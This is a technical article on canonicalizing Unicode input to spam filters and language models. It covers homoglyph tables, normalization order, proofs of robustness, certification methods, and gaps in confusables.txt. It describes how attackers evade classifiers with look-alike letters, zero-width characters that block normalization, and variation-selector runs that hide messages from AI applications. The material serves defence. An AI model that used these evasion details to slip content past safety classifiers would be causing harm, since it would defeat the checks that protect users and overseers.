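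A language model or classifier takes one string as input instead of comparing two, and it was trained on text in which people write "money" far more often than "rnoney". Because a skeleton replaces "m" with "rn", feeding skeletons to the model would damage every message containing an m, including messages from honest users. The Unicode Consortium states that software should not use the mappings to normalize identifiers, and describes a skeleton as "a hodgepodge of different scripts" unfit for display. It compares a skeleton to a hash code, which programs compute only to compare with other hash codes. The mappings can also change between versions of Unicode, so anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update.

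A canonicalizer for model input needs a table that prefers common Latin letters, at least where the text is in English. Such a table maps Cyrillic а to Latin a and leaves basic Latin letters and digits unchanged. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the software developer paultendo describes one for checking usernames. It began with the roughly 6,565 lines of the Unicode Consortium's confusables.txt, of which about 1,400 map a single character to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC already handles more than half of these, so paultendo kept the other 605 and added eight small capitals that the file lacks, for a total of 613. The next table compares the results of the two methods.

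| Stored | Skeleton | NFKC, then a Latin-preferring table |
|---|---|---|
| money | rnoney | money |
| Invoice 10 | lnvoice lO | Invoice 10 |
| teſt (with a long s, U+017F) | teft | test |
| cœur | coeur | cœur |
| paypal with Cyrillic letters | paypal | paypal |

The Latin-preferring table gives up some protection to keep text readable. It leaves "rnoney" and "money" as different strings, and it doesn't connect l, I and 1. An attacker can therefore still fool people with some substitutions that the skeleton would catch. The table also rewrites genuine Russian words containing letters that look like Latin ones, which is a serious fault in a multilingual service.

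The username checker uses its table only to reject names, and its author advises against rewriting them. That advice suits usernames, because someone whose name is refused can choose another. A mail filter or chatbot can't refuse every message with a Cyrillic letter in it, so a canonicalizer for ordinary text usually has to rewrite it.

Some programs that compare names also make exceptions to the Consortium's table. paultendo notes in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* that the chat server Ergo offers a variant of the skeleton without the rule for m, to reduce false alarms. The developer of libu8ident, a library that checks names in C and C++ programs, calls the default list "extremely buggy" and makes at least seven exceptions for ASCII characters and twelve for Greek. Such exceptions are reasonable, but programs that make different ones no longer compute the same canonical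 form.

### Where confusables.txt and NFKC disagree

Many canonicalizers apply both NFKC and a look-alike table, which sometimes map the same character to different ones. For example, the long s (ſ, U+017F) is an old form of s common in eighteenth-century printing, so NFKC turns it into s. Codepoints' *U+017F Latin Small Letter Long S* lists it as a compatibility version of s. The look-alike table confusables.txt turns it into f, the letter it resembles.

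paultendo counted 31 such characters, ignoring the difference between capitals and small letters.

| Characters | Number | Prototype in confusables.txt | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s | 1 | f | s |
| Styled capital I, such as mathematical bold or full-width | 16 | l | I |
| Styled digit zero | 7 | O | 0 |
| Styled digit one | 7 | l | 1 |

The count covers only characters that the file maps to a single Latin letter or digit, so it leaves out conflicts where the prototype has two letters. For instance, a mathematical bold m becomes m under NFKC but rn in a skeleton.

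The figure of 31 comes from Unicode 16.0 data, and there have been two versions since. The Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to confusables.txt for version 18.0, and *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) marks the new files as final. Unicode's stability policy fixes the normalization of characters already in the standard, so a conflict can disappear only if confusables.txt changes. Scherer and Hadley's lists of removals and corrections from January 2026 include none of the 31 characters. The additions they list mostly concern scripts such as Thaana and Khmer and the bar-shaped punctuation of Indian scripts. The 31 conflicts probably remain in version 18.0, but the total could be different, so a developer should recount it from the files in use.

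In the first of two articles, paultendo called the 31 mappings wrong for any system that normalizes its input before checking it. Paultendo withdrew that description in the second article, after a survey of how real systems use the table. Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, and ICU, a widely used Unicode library, apply NFD before the lookup, as UTS #39 requires. The Rust programming language uses NFC, and the Python library behind django-registration, an add-on for creating user accounts, looks up raw characters. None of the surveyed systems applies NFKC as part of the lookup, so the disputed mappings are in active use and correctly reflect how the characters look.

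The result depends on the order of the two operations. If the program runs NFKC first, the long s becomes s before the program applies the table, so the line that maps long s to f never applies. If the program applies the table first, "teſt" becomes "teft", and running NFKC afterward can't restore the s.

According to paultendo, none of the disputed characters lets a fake name through a checker that rejects every name containing a listed confusable. A filter that looks for banned words is more vulnerable. If it compares skeletons, "ſcam" becomes "fcarn", which doesn't match "scarn", the skeleton of "scam", although many people would still understand the word. If the filter applies NFKC first, it finds the match.

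NFKC followed by a Latin-preferring table is better for text that a model will read, because it keeps ordinary letters and digits as people write them. The skeleton is better for deciding whether two names look alike. A system can use both, but the model and any filter in front of it should receive text from the same canonicalizer. Otherwise the filter might check "fcarn" while the model reads "scam".

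## What does canonicalization guarantee, and why?

Canonicalization guarantees that a model gives the same output for all strings that the canonicalizer maps to the same form. This holds for any model and any number of hidden changes by the attacker. The proof takes one line, but it is harder to show that a real canonicalizer maps all the variants to the same form, because its steps can interfere with one another.

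### The theorem

Let c be the canonicalizer and f everything that runs after it, such as a spam filter or a language model with its tokenizer. The whole system returns f(c(x)) for a text x. As before, S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may send.

The theorem assumes only that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in S(x). Since f then receives the same string for x′ as for x, f(c(x′)) = f(c(x)).

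The proof assumes only that f depends on the text solely through c(x), so an operator can replace the model without a new proof. If f chooses its words at random, as chatbots usually do, two runs may give different answers, but each answer has the same probability for every variant. The proof fails if another component reads the raw text.

The theorem also determines accuracy under attack. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of examples whose every permitted variant a system gets right. For most systems, nobody can compute this figure exactly. A search for harmful variants overestimates it, and a certificate based on cautious bounds underestimates it.

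With a canonicalizer that meets the premise, the system is either right on all variants of a text or wrong on all of them. Robust accuracy therefore equals the accuracy of f on canonicalized clean text, which an ordinary test can measure. This holds for any perturbation budget, so many hidden changes do no more damage than one.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports the effect of a homoglyph attack on 520 prompts. The attack changed 5.5% of the classifier's decisions and lowered its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.496 to 0.477. With a canonicalizer in front, the attack changed no decisions and the score returned to 0.496. This matches the theorem's prediction, but it is weak evidence about real attackers because the developers wrote both the attack and the table that reverses it.

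### Proving the premise one character at a time

The premise is easiest to prove for a canonicalizer that handles each character separately. Let m be a table that gives a replacement for every character. It replaces the zero-width space with nothing, Cyrillic а with Latin a, and Latin a with itself. The canonicalizer looks up each character in turn and joins the results:

c(x₁x₂…xₙ) = m(x₁)m(x₂)…m(xₙ)

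It follows that c(uv) = c(u)c(v) for any strings u and v, so canonicalizing two parts of a text separately and joining them gives the same result as canonicalizing the whole.

Suppose the attacker may make any number of edits, each of which either inserts an invisible character i, for which m(i) is empty, or replaces a character a with a look-alike b, for which m(a) = m(b). It follows by induction on the number of edits that c never changes.

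1. With no edits, the string is still x, so its canonical form is c(x).
2. Assume that every string y reachable in k edits satisfies c(y) = c(x), and consider one more edit.
3. If the edit inserts i, then y = uv becomes uiv. Its canonical form is c(u)m(i)c(v), which equals c(u)c(v) because m(i) is empty, and this is c(y).
4. If the edit replaces a with b, then y = uav becomes ubv. Its canonical form is c(u)m(b)c(v), which equals c(u)m(a)c(v), and this is again c(y).

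So the claim holds for k + 1 edits, and therefore for any number of them. The same argument covers a look-alike whose prototype has several characters, such as œ and "oe", as long as the table maps both to the same result.

The induction uses only facts about individual characters, so a finite check is enough. A short program can go through the roughly 160,000 assigned characters and confirm that each invisible one maps to nothing and each listed confusable maps to the same result as its prototype. If the check passes, the premise holds for strings of any length. The developer must also confirm that the software looks up each character separately, and should repeat the check whenever the tables change. The check can't find look-alikes that are missing from the list.

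The check would catch mistakes such as a chain in the table. If a table sent the Coptic letter ⲥ to the Greek sigma and the sigma to Latin c, a single lookup would give different results for the Coptic letter and c. The Unicode Consortium now publishes its table with such chains resolved, but acknowledges that versions before 7.0 did not always resolve them.

Rules that depend on the surrounding text need more than this check. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence for Facebook posts that includes a step called Unicode Canonicalization, which replaces look-alikes using a fixed table. A separate rule removes characters inserted between letters, but it acts on a word only if at least half of its characters are not letters or digits. The rule would clean a word with a zero-width character after every letter but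 miss a word with only one, so an attacker would do better with fewer changes.

### Deletions and reorderings

Deletions need a different argument, because the effect of a backspace depends on the character before it. Suppose the output so far is w when the canonicalizer reaches an extra letter and its backspace. The letter adds one character to w, and the backspace removes it, leaving w again. The canonicalizer then processes the rest of the text as it would have without the pair, so any number of such pairs leaves the result unchanged.

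To handle reordered text, the canonicalizer computes the display order itself. Two strings that Unicode's bidirectional algorithm displays identically, apart from their controls, therefore produce the same output once the controls are removed. The proof of this covers readers whose software follows the algorithm and uses the same paragraph direction.

### One evaluation for millions of strings

Suppose an attacker inserts five invisible characters, each chosen from the three used in the 2021 experiments, into a 20-character text that contains none. The result has 25 characters. There are C(25,5) = 53,130 ways to choose the positions of the invisible characters and 3⁵ = 243 ways to fill them, so the attacker can produce 53,130 × 243 = 12,910,590 different strings.

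Suppose an attacker inserts five characters into a 20-character text, each chosen from three invisible characters. This can produce about 12.9 million strings, and running a model on all of them at a hundredth of a second each would take about 36 hours. With ten insertions there are about 1.8 trillion strings, and the same test would take more than 500 years. A canonicalizer that removes the three characters maps all of these strings to the original text, so a single run of the model covers them all.

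### When the steps interact

A full canonicalizer also applies a normalization form, which does not handle characters separately. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one. For example, "a" followed by a combining circumflex is in NFD, and so is a combining dot below on its own, but in the joined string the dot has to come before the circumflex. The rule c(uv) = c(u)c(v) therefore fails, and so does the induction that relies on it.

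An attacker can use an invisible character to stop NFC from joining a letter and its accent. The letter é can be written as U+00E9 or as e followed by the combining accent U+0301. NFC normally converts the second spelling to the first, but not if the attacker puts a zero-width space between the e and the accent. Under the definition quoted in Sasaki (2006), any starter between a letter and an accent blocks them from joining. A starter is a character that stays in place when normalization sorts combining marks, and the zero-width space is one.

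| Order of steps | Stored as U+00E9 | Stored as U+0065 U+200B U+0301 |
|---|---|---|
| NFC, then remove invisible characters | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| Remove invisible characters, then NFC | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |

If NFC runs before the step that removes zero-width spaces, a zero-width space between e and a combining acute accent stops NFC from joining them. The next step removes the space but leaves the letter and accent as separate characters. Both steps work correctly, but the model receives a different string than it would if the input had no zero-width space. If the removal step runs first, the model receives é in both cases.

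A chain of steps meets the premise if any difference a step leaves between the variants is removed by a later step. In the second row, removing the invisible character leaves variants that differ only in how they spell é, and NFC removes that difference. In the first row, NFC leaves a difference that the removal step can't repair.

The second NFD in the Unicode Consortium's internalSkeleton handles the é example, but not a rarer case in which the Hebrew letter shin has a sin dot (U+05C2) and an acute accent. NFD normally puts the dot first, whichever mark the writer typed first. If the accent comes first and a zero-width space separates the two, the first NFD can't reorder them. The table then replaces the sin dot with an ordinary dot above, which belongs to the same ordering class as the accent, and NFD never changes the order of marks within a class. The spellings with and without the zero-width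 space therefore end up with different skeletons. Removing invisible characters before the first NFD avoids the problem.

Deletions can interact with invisible characters too. If an attacker stores a, k, U+200B (a zero-width space) and a backspace, a program that carries out deletions first removes the zero-width space and keeps the k. A terminal that gives the zero-width space no width shows no k. It is safer to remove zero-width characters before carrying out deletions, but to keep the bidirectional controls until the program has worked out the display order. Look-alike replacement must come after that because, as the Unicode Consortium notes, replacing characters can change their direction class, so reversing these two steps can give a different result.

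### Idempotence

A function c is idempotent if applying it a second time changes nothing, so that c(c(x)) = c(x) for every x. Idempotence is a different property from the theorem's premise. A function that returns every string unchanged is idempotent but merges nothing. bidiSkeleton can merge reordered strings but is not idempotent, because a second run reverses Hebrew words again.

If the canonicalizer makes only changes that the attacker could also make, the premise implies idempotence. Here c(x) is one of the variants of x, so the premise requires c(c(x)) to equal c(x). Any string whose second pass differs from its first therefore disproves the premise for that canonicalizer. This makes idempotence a quick test, though passing it does not prove the premise.

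*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of machine-written text, describes its cleaning pipeline as "deterministic and idempotent". The pipeline replaces look-alikes, applies NFKD, removes combining marks, applies NFC and then removes format characters, including the zero-width space. A pipeline with this order is not idempotent for every input. For example, the Korean syllable 가 can also be written as two letters, ᄀ and ᅡ. If a zero-width space separates them, NFC can't join them. The pipeline then removes the space and returns two letters, which a second run would join.

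Accented Cyrillic letters may cause the same kind of fault. NFKD splits the Russian letter ё into Cyrillic е and a diaeresis, which the pipeline then drops. Look-alike replacement has already run by then, so unless its table has an entry for ё, the е stays Cyrillic until a second run turns it into Latin e. Neither fault matters much for ordinary English text, but an attacker can deliberately use such characters.

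The same problem arises in Internet standards. *PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017) sets out rules for preparing and comparing usernames and similar strings, and these rules convert capitals to lowercase before normalizing. *Applying the rules three times to get a stable output string?* (2017), a mailing-list message about the standard, gives the symbols ℌ (U+210C) and ₨ (U+20A8) as cases where a second pass changes the result. ℌ has no lowercase form, so the first pass leaves it unchanged until NFKC turns it into a capital H, which only the second pass converts to h. In the same way, ₨ becomes "Rs" and then "rs".

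The standard tells programs to reapply the rules until the output stops changing. Repetition never separates strings that one pass has merged, and it may merge more. It would also fix the Korean example. However, with bidiSkeleton the output would never stop changing for most Hebrew words, because they would keep switching between two orders.

Even NFC was once not idempotent. The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigenda to the Unicode Standard* lists the fault as affecting versions 3.0.0 to 4.0.1 and corrected in version 4.1.0, in March 2005. Because of Unicode's stability policy, a proof that relies on NFC now still holds after an update for strings of already assigned characters, but a proof that relies on the look-alike table must be checked again.

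### What the guarantee leaves open

A canonicalizer that maps every string to the empty string satisfies the theorem and resists every attack, but f then gives the same answer to every message. Jones and colleagues call the two competing goals stability, meaning that variants of a text share one result, and fidelity, meaning that different texts keep different results. The theorem guarantees only stability. Correct output also depends on f and on how much information c preserves.

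Canonicalization can merge strings that have different meanings. The Unicode Consortium gives an example from Persian, where one sequence of letters means "names of" and the same sequence containing a zero-width non-joiner means "a letter". A canonicalizer that removes all invisible characters sends the same word to the model in both cases, so only the context can indicate which meaning was intended. If two complete texts have different correct answers and c merges them, every f is wrong on at least one of them.

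The harm from merging inputs depends on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a system that only decides whether a number is odd or even can safely merge 2 and 6, but one that needs the remainder after division by three can't. A canonicalizer that works well for a spam filter may therefore be unsuitable for a translator.

People may also disagree with the classes, and this problem has no complete solution. If c(A) = c(B) and c(B) = c(C), then c(A) = c(C), but looking alike is not transitive in this way. The digit 1 can pass for a small l, and a small l can pass for the vertical bar |, yet many readers can easily tell 1 from |. Any c that merges 1 with l and l with | must also merge 1 with |, so no c can merge exactly the strings that look alike.

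The same difficulty arises with any threshold. If two glyphs count as alike when they differ by at most t, then A and C can differ by as much as 2t while each is within t of B. A longer chain can join glyphs that have almost nothing in common. A canonicalizer must therefore either merge some pairs that people can distinguish or leave some look-alike pairs separate.

The Unicode Consortium chose to merge more characters rather than fewer. It acknowledges that its method may be "overly inclusive", and says that measuring how similar two characters look would need much more computation and better data. Merging more is the right choice for a security guarantee, because an attacker can exploit any look-alike pair left separate. English text loses little information when a class has one common letter and many characters that English never uses, but much more when a class contains several common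 characters, such as 1, l and I.

### Other ways to certify a text system

Canonicalization covers an unlimited number of changes of a few listed kinds, whereas other certificates cover a limited number of changes of almost any kind. Randomized smoothing, for example, runs a classifier on many randomly damaged copies of an input and takes the most common answer. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to text by deleting 80% to 95% of the words at random. Two similar texts often produce the same fragments after so much deletion, so their scores can't differ much.

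The method gives each text a certified radius, the number of words that an attacker may insert, delete or replace without changing the answer. If p is the share of words deleted, μ₁ a lower bound on the winning answer's score and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the radius is log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2), rounded down. At a deletion rate of 90%, the radius is at most six words, even when every copy gives the same answer. The median radius ranged from two to eight words across the five datasets and was six on two of them. An attacker who hid one character in each of nine words would exceed all of these medians.

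Each certificate in *CERT-ED* took 4,000 runs of the classifier, plus 1,000 for the prediction, and holds with 95% confidence. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete more words from longer texts and report an average radius more than 50% larger, but the radius is still limited. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on the 2024 certificate and proposes a substitute for insertions that needs less compute.

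Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values that each number inside a neural network could take over all permitted inputs. If the correct answer's lowest possible score is higher than every other answer's highest, no permitted change can alter the result. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) computes these bounds in only two passes through the network. According to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the bounds may be loose unless developers train the network to tighten them.

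Jones and colleagues report that the bounds also loosen as networks get deeper and are useless for a model as large as BERT. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) explains that the method needs each input value to lie within a fixed range. That suits substitutions, which don't change a text's length, but not insertions.

| Method | Changes covered | Limit on changes | Strength of the guarantee |
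|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalization | Listed invisible characters and look-alikes | None | Certain, for any model |
| Randomized deletion (*CERT-ED*) | Any inserted, deleted or replaced words | Median of two to eight words | 95% confidence |
| Interval bound propagation | Listed substitutions | Set in advance | Certain, but often too loose for large models |

### What happens when typos are mixed in

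An attacker can combine hidden changes with ordinary misspellings, for example by sending "verfy your account" with a Cyrillic о in "account". The canonicalizer restores the Latin o but leaves "verfy" unchanged. Let x′ be the attacked text and t the same text with only the visible changes. Hidden edits never alter the canonical form, so c(x′) = c(t). The system therefore gives both the same answer, and the combined attack does exactly as much damage as the typos alone.

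Canonicalization is useful even though it does not correct spelling, because any protection the model has against typos in canonicalized text also applies to typos with hidden changes added. For instance, if a smoothing certificate runs on canonicalized text, only the visible edits count towards its radius.

Typos are much harder to merge than look-alikes, because a typo can turn one ordinary word into another. Bhalerao and colleagues found 26 dictionary words one character away from "like", including "bike", "lice" and "live". They also examined a canonicalizer that represents each word by its letters, ignoring their order. It protects completely against scrambled letters, but in a dictionary of 466,551 words, 312,790 (about two-thirds) shared their letters with at least one other word.

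Jones and colleagues tried to merge typos. They allowed the attacker one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. The sentence "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 variants. They grouped the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters and replaced each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. They assigned each typo outside this vocabulary to the cluster of the most frequent word it could have come from.

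Their first method put any two words that shared a possible typo in the same cluster. "At" and "aunt" went together because both can become "aut". "At" and "about" also ended up in one cluster, although they have no typo in common, because other words linked them. This is the non-transitivity problem again, and here it merges common words with different meanings. Their second method ignored some of these links to keep frequent words apart, so a few words had typos in more than one cluster.

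With the second method, the theorem's premise that all variants of a text have a single result held for 66% of the examples in a set of film reviews and 25% of those in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the other texts had fewer than nine possible results, so the team could run the model on each result and still calculate robust accuracy exactly. They counted a text as a failure if it had more than 10,000 possible results, which happened for 0.009% of examples.

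The table gives averages over six language tasks, all using the BERT model.

| System | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under typo attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with the first clustering | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with the second clustering | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are exact, while the first two come from a limited search and are probably too high. Merging typos thus gave a large gain under attack but lost at least ten percentage points on clean text. That loss may be acceptable for a filter under constant attack, but it is large for a system whose users are mostly honest.

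Bhalerao and colleagues instead handled typos with a learned component that gives words with similar spellings similar numerical representations, so a misspelling should change the classifier's input only slightly. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random offending post above a random harmless one. Under attack, their system's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.67, while that of a system using standard word-fragment representations fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The learned component made the system more stable, but it comes with no proof of robustness, because even a small change in the input can alter a classifier's decision.

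## Which look-alikes and hidden differences does it miss?

A canonicalizer misses look-alikes that are not in its table, pairs that it could merge only by damaging ordinary words, and differences that arise outside the stored string. The theorem still holds in these cases because it covers only strings with the same canonical form, but an attacker needs just one usable gap. For example, if the table maps Cyrillic а to Latin a but lacks another character that looks like a, an attacker can write "paypal" with that character, and the model will receive the altered spelling.

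### Why the table is never complete

confusables.txt is one fixed list, but which characters look alike depends on the font. Many sans-serif fonts draw capital I and small l as the same stroke, while most serif fonts draw them differently. Italics can change the shapes as well. Upright Cyrillic т looks like a small capital T, but many fonts draw its italic form like a Latin m. The same fonts draw italic и like u and italic п like n, so the Russian word тип, meaning "type", can pass for "mun". The table gives each character one prototype regardless of style. To catch both resemblances, it would have to put the small capital T and m in one class.

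The table also grows only as fast as volunteers can check suggestions. In July 2021 someone reported that the inverted exclamation mark ¡ looks like i. The Unicode working group responsible for the file agreed and noted that people commonly swap the two online, playfully or to get around simple filters. It added the pair more than four years later, according to Scherer and Hadley (2025), *UTC #185 properties feedback & recommendations*. David Corbett submitted many pairs in 2018 and 2019, and Scherer and Hadley's January 2026 report adds 23 lines based on his suggestions, mostly for Thaana, Khmer and other Asian scripts. The group gave these the highest priority because both sides of each pair are allowed in identifiers.

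That priority reflects the table's original purpose of protecting names. Ordinary text can contain any character, including many that the standard advises against in identifiers. The Unicode Consortium also states that scripts in limited use, such as Balinese, "have not been a priority for examination for confusables". A filter applied to whole messages therefore relies on the table even for the characters its editors have examined least.

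New characters can wait years for look-alike data. Several Indian scripts have a small sign that marks an abbreviation, and Unicode has added many of these signs, but most had no entry in the table. The Sharada sign had an entry, but it wrongly paired a filled dot with a hollow ring, an error Corbett had reported in December 2018. The October 2025 report divides 14 such signs into two groups, one resembling the degree sign and the other the middle dot.

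### What changed in Unicode 18.0

Unicode 18.0, published on 16 September 2026, adds 13,007 characters, for a total of 172,808, according to the Unicode Consortium's release announcement. Constable (2026), in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback*, gave 13,047 new characters for the draft and said that the committee could still remove some with strong justification.

Of the new characters, 11,328 belong to Seal, a Chinese script that dates back to about 200 BCE. They are unlikely to help anyone imitate English. Chisoi, a small modern alphabet from north-east India with its own digits, is a more plausible source of look-alikes. The working group prepares the security data for new characters after their general properties. In January 2026 it had drafted the general properties of proposed characters but had not started on their security data.

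The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* describes the revisions to confusables.txt, which the September announcement does not mention. The Consortium has since labelled the version 18.0 security files final. The editors removed many unused lines, corrected others and added new pairs from "a large backlog of public contributions". They incorporated only parts of that backlog, so the file still lacks some known look-alikes. The working group's two reports give examples of each kind of change.

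| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New pair | ¡ and i | "w¡n" now has the same skeleton as "win" |
| New pair | ㅇ (a Korean letter) and o | The Korean letter can no longer hide a Latin o |
| New group | 25 single and double bars from Indian and other scripts, matched to one or two vertical bars | The bars now count as alike |
| Wrong character corrected | The table matched the Elbasan letter she (U+1051C) to C, but the look-alike is se (U+1051B) | she no longer matches C |
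| Wrong target corrected | The table matched the Warang Citi letter ya (U+118C4) to z instead of y | ya now matches y |
| Unused line removed | Ȧ and Å | None |

A line in the file does not guarantee protection. The file had a line pairing Ȧ with Å, but the software never looked it up because NFD first splits Ȧ into A and a dot, and Å into A and a ring. The table did not treat the dot and the ring as alike either, so the two letters had different skeletons. A developer who searched the file would have found the pair and wrongly concluded that the algorithm merged the two letters. It is better to run the canonicalizer on both characters and compare the results.

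The bars were discovered by accident. The Consortium's database of language data uses the vertical bar | as a special symbol. Contributors sometimes typed a similar mark from their own script instead, a mistake the table is meant to catch. In Hindi, that mark is the danda, which ends a sentence.

### What an upgrade does to the guarantee

The Unicode Consortium promises that once it publishes a version, it will never change any property that affects the normalization of the characters in that version. These properties include how a character decomposes and where a combining mark goes in the standard order. The promise also covers case folding, which software uses to compare text without regard to capitals.

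Unicode's stability policy prevents some changes even when there is a good reason for them. In 2025 an error report and a formal proposal asked the Consortium to make ẞ the standard capital of the German letter ß, after the German spelling council had changed its recommendation. Scherer and Hadley reply that the policy forbids it. Unicode has to record some corrections elsewhere, such as in DoNotEmit.txt, a data file that lists characters and sequences with preferred replacements. NFC leaves some of these unchanged, including ŉ, whose preferred replacement is an apostrophe followed by n.

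confusables.txt carries no such promise, and its editors can add, correct or delete pairs in any release. An upgrade can therefore affect a guarantee in several ways. Let c₁₇ be a canonicalizer built from the version 17.0 table and c₁₈ the same program with the version 18.0 table.

- A new line enlarges the set of changes that the proof covers. c₁₈ merges "w¡n" with "win", which c₁₇ keeps apart.
- A deleted or corrected line can reduce the set. c₁₇ merges the Elbasan letter she with C, and c₁₈ does not. That loss is harmless, because the two don't look alike, but an old claim that covered "all listed confusables" no longer describes the same strings.
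- Either kind of change can alter the canonical form of honest text. Accuracy measured with c₁₇ may then be wrong for c₁₈.

Hindi provides an example of the last effect. The skeleton procedure already puts the vertical bar in the same class as l, I and 1. Once the danda joins that class, the skeleton of an ordinary Hindi sentence ends in a Latin l instead of a danda. A canonicalizer that imports the new table without exceptions would send that l to the model. The theorem would still hold, but the model would receive different input for every sentence that ends in a danda.

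Normalization has a smaller gap of the same kind, because its stability promise covers only characters that already exist. A program built for Unicode 17.0 leaves unassigned code points as they are. If version 18.0 makes one of them a combining mark, newer software may move that mark past another to put them in the standard order. Two components with different Unicode versions can then produce different strings from the same message, even though both use NFC correctly.

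Such mismatches are likely because software adopts new versions at different times. The ICU library adopted Unicode 18.0 on 27 October 2026, about six weeks after the standard came out. Programs that bundle an older copy of ICU will take longer.

A guarantee should therefore name the version of each data file it relies on. If the developer keeps those files fixed, the proof remains valid but its coverage gradually goes out of date. The developer can instead upgrade, repeat the character-by-character check and measure clean accuracy again. Without the accuracy test, a change like the one to the danda could go unnoticed.

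### Finding unlisted homoglyphs by comparing glyphs

Software can search for homoglyphs before anyone reports them. It draws each character in a chosen font, compares the images and lists the pairs that differ by less than a set amount.

Suzuki and colleagues (*ShamFinder*, 2019) used this method to find deceptive domain names. They drew characters in GNU Unifont, counted the pixels that differed between each pair, and built a database of thousands of close pairs, most of them missing from confusables.txt. Pixel counts are only a proxy for human judgement, so they also asked crowd workers to rate how confusable sample pairs were.

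The results of such a search depend on the font. Unifont is convenient because it covers a very large part of Unicode, but it draws every character on a grid only 16 pixels high. Small differences that are clear in print can disappear at that size, so the search may report pairs that readers would tell apart. It may also miss pairs that look alike only in commonly used fonts.

Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, instead trained a neural network that converts the picture of a character into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking characters. The network reached an average precision of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, at deciding whether two characters are homoglyphs. They then used it to predict more than 8,000 previously unrecorded homoglyphs. They report early signs that many of these are correct, which is much weaker evidence than checking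 each one, so the predictions are best treated as candidates.

A canonicalizer needs whole classes of look-alike characters, not just pairs, and classes are harder to find. Deng and colleagues sorted characters into classes that scored 0.592 for overlap with the reference classes, against 0.430 for a simple baseline. A pair-finder that makes few errors can still produce poor classes, because one wrong link can join two large groups.

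In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues also grouped characters by the similarity of their rendered images. Their attacks used a Unicode list instead, so their results do not show how well look-alikes found through image similarity would work against a model.

Attackers can run the same searches, and they have the advantage because they can try a few candidates on a screen and keep the one that looks best, while a developer has to decide about thousands. Each wrong entry may also change legitimate text in some language. A reasonable compromise is to search the fonts that a service's own users see, add the closest matches to common Latin letters and have a person check those entries. This would close the most important gaps, but the table would still be incomplete.

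### Pairs that ordinary words depend on

Some well-known look-alikes are left unmerged because merging them would do too much harm. A table meant for model input has to keep the ASCII characters 1, l and I separate, so "paypaI" with a capital I, the trick from July 2000, passes through unchanged.

A rule could use the surrounding characters, for instance to turn an l between two digits into a 1. That would repair "2l5" but not "paypaI". It would also need its own proof, because the result for each character would no longer depend on that character alone, and it would damage product codes and passwords that mix letters with digits.

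The letter pair rn and its look-alike m cause a similar problem. A rule that contracts rn to m would change "modern" to "modem" and "corner" to "comer", while the skeleton's rule turns "modem" into "modern". Any canonicalizer that treats rn and m as the same merges each pair of words, whichever spelling it uses as the standard. This is acceptable for a filter that compares domain names, but a model reading a complaint about a broken modem needs to distinguish "modem" from "modern".

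Chinese has the same conflict. Scherer and Hadley list the pair 末 and 未, which differ mainly in which of two horizontal strokes is longer. The first means "end" and the second "not yet", and both are common. Merging them is useful for comparing names, but in running text it would remove meaning that readers rely on.

The table deliberately excludes visible misspellings and noticeable substitutions such as "fr33". The ¡ in "w¡n" is a borderline case, since many readers would notice it on a large screen but miss it on a phone. Wherever the editors set the cutoff, an attacker can use substitutions just outside it.

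### Blank, unassigned and private characters

Deleting every character with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point leaves some blank-looking characters in the text. The Braille pattern with no raised dots (U+2800) usually looks like a space, but Unicode classes it as a symbol, so it isn't deleted. The October 2025 report has an item on look-alike data for this character. A canonicalizer can replace it with a space if its users don't write Braille.

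Ordinary spaces and line breaks can hide differences too. Extra spaces at the end of a line are invisible, and a line break looks like automatic wrapping if it falls where the text would have wrapped anyway. A canonicalizer can delete trailing spaces and reduce runs of spaces to one, but that damages code and tables laid out with spaces. Line breaks are harder to normalize because where a text wraps depends on the width of the reader's window.

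Variation selectors do have the property, so a canonicalizer that uses it removes them. One that relies on its own list of zero-width characters may omit them, which would leave a model open to the kind of noise that Zhuo and colleagues tested. There are 256 selectors, enough to represent every possible byte, so a run of them can also encode a hidden message unrelated to the visible text.

In version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium responded to this risk by clarifying which uses of variation selectors conform to the standard and recommending that software make other uses visible. It did so because research has shown that invisible sequences of these characters "can be used to attack modern AI applications". Some attacks will become noticeable if display software follows the recommendation, but until then the canonicalizer has to handle them.

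Selectors also have legitimate uses, for example in mathematics. A canonicalizer could keep a selector only where it forms a sequence registered in Unicode. This would block long hidden messages, but an attacker could still add or drop a permitted selector, which would change the string the model receives while the text looks nearly identical. The list of registered sequences also changes, and the beta of version 18.0 had 27 new ones, for Chinese strokes, mathematical operators and a script z.

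Unicode assigns no meaning to its 137,468 private-use code points, which organisations can define as they like. Companies use them for logos and icons, but a font can draw any of them as an ordinary letter. No general look-alike table can cover them, because the same code point may be a logo in one font and the letter a in another.

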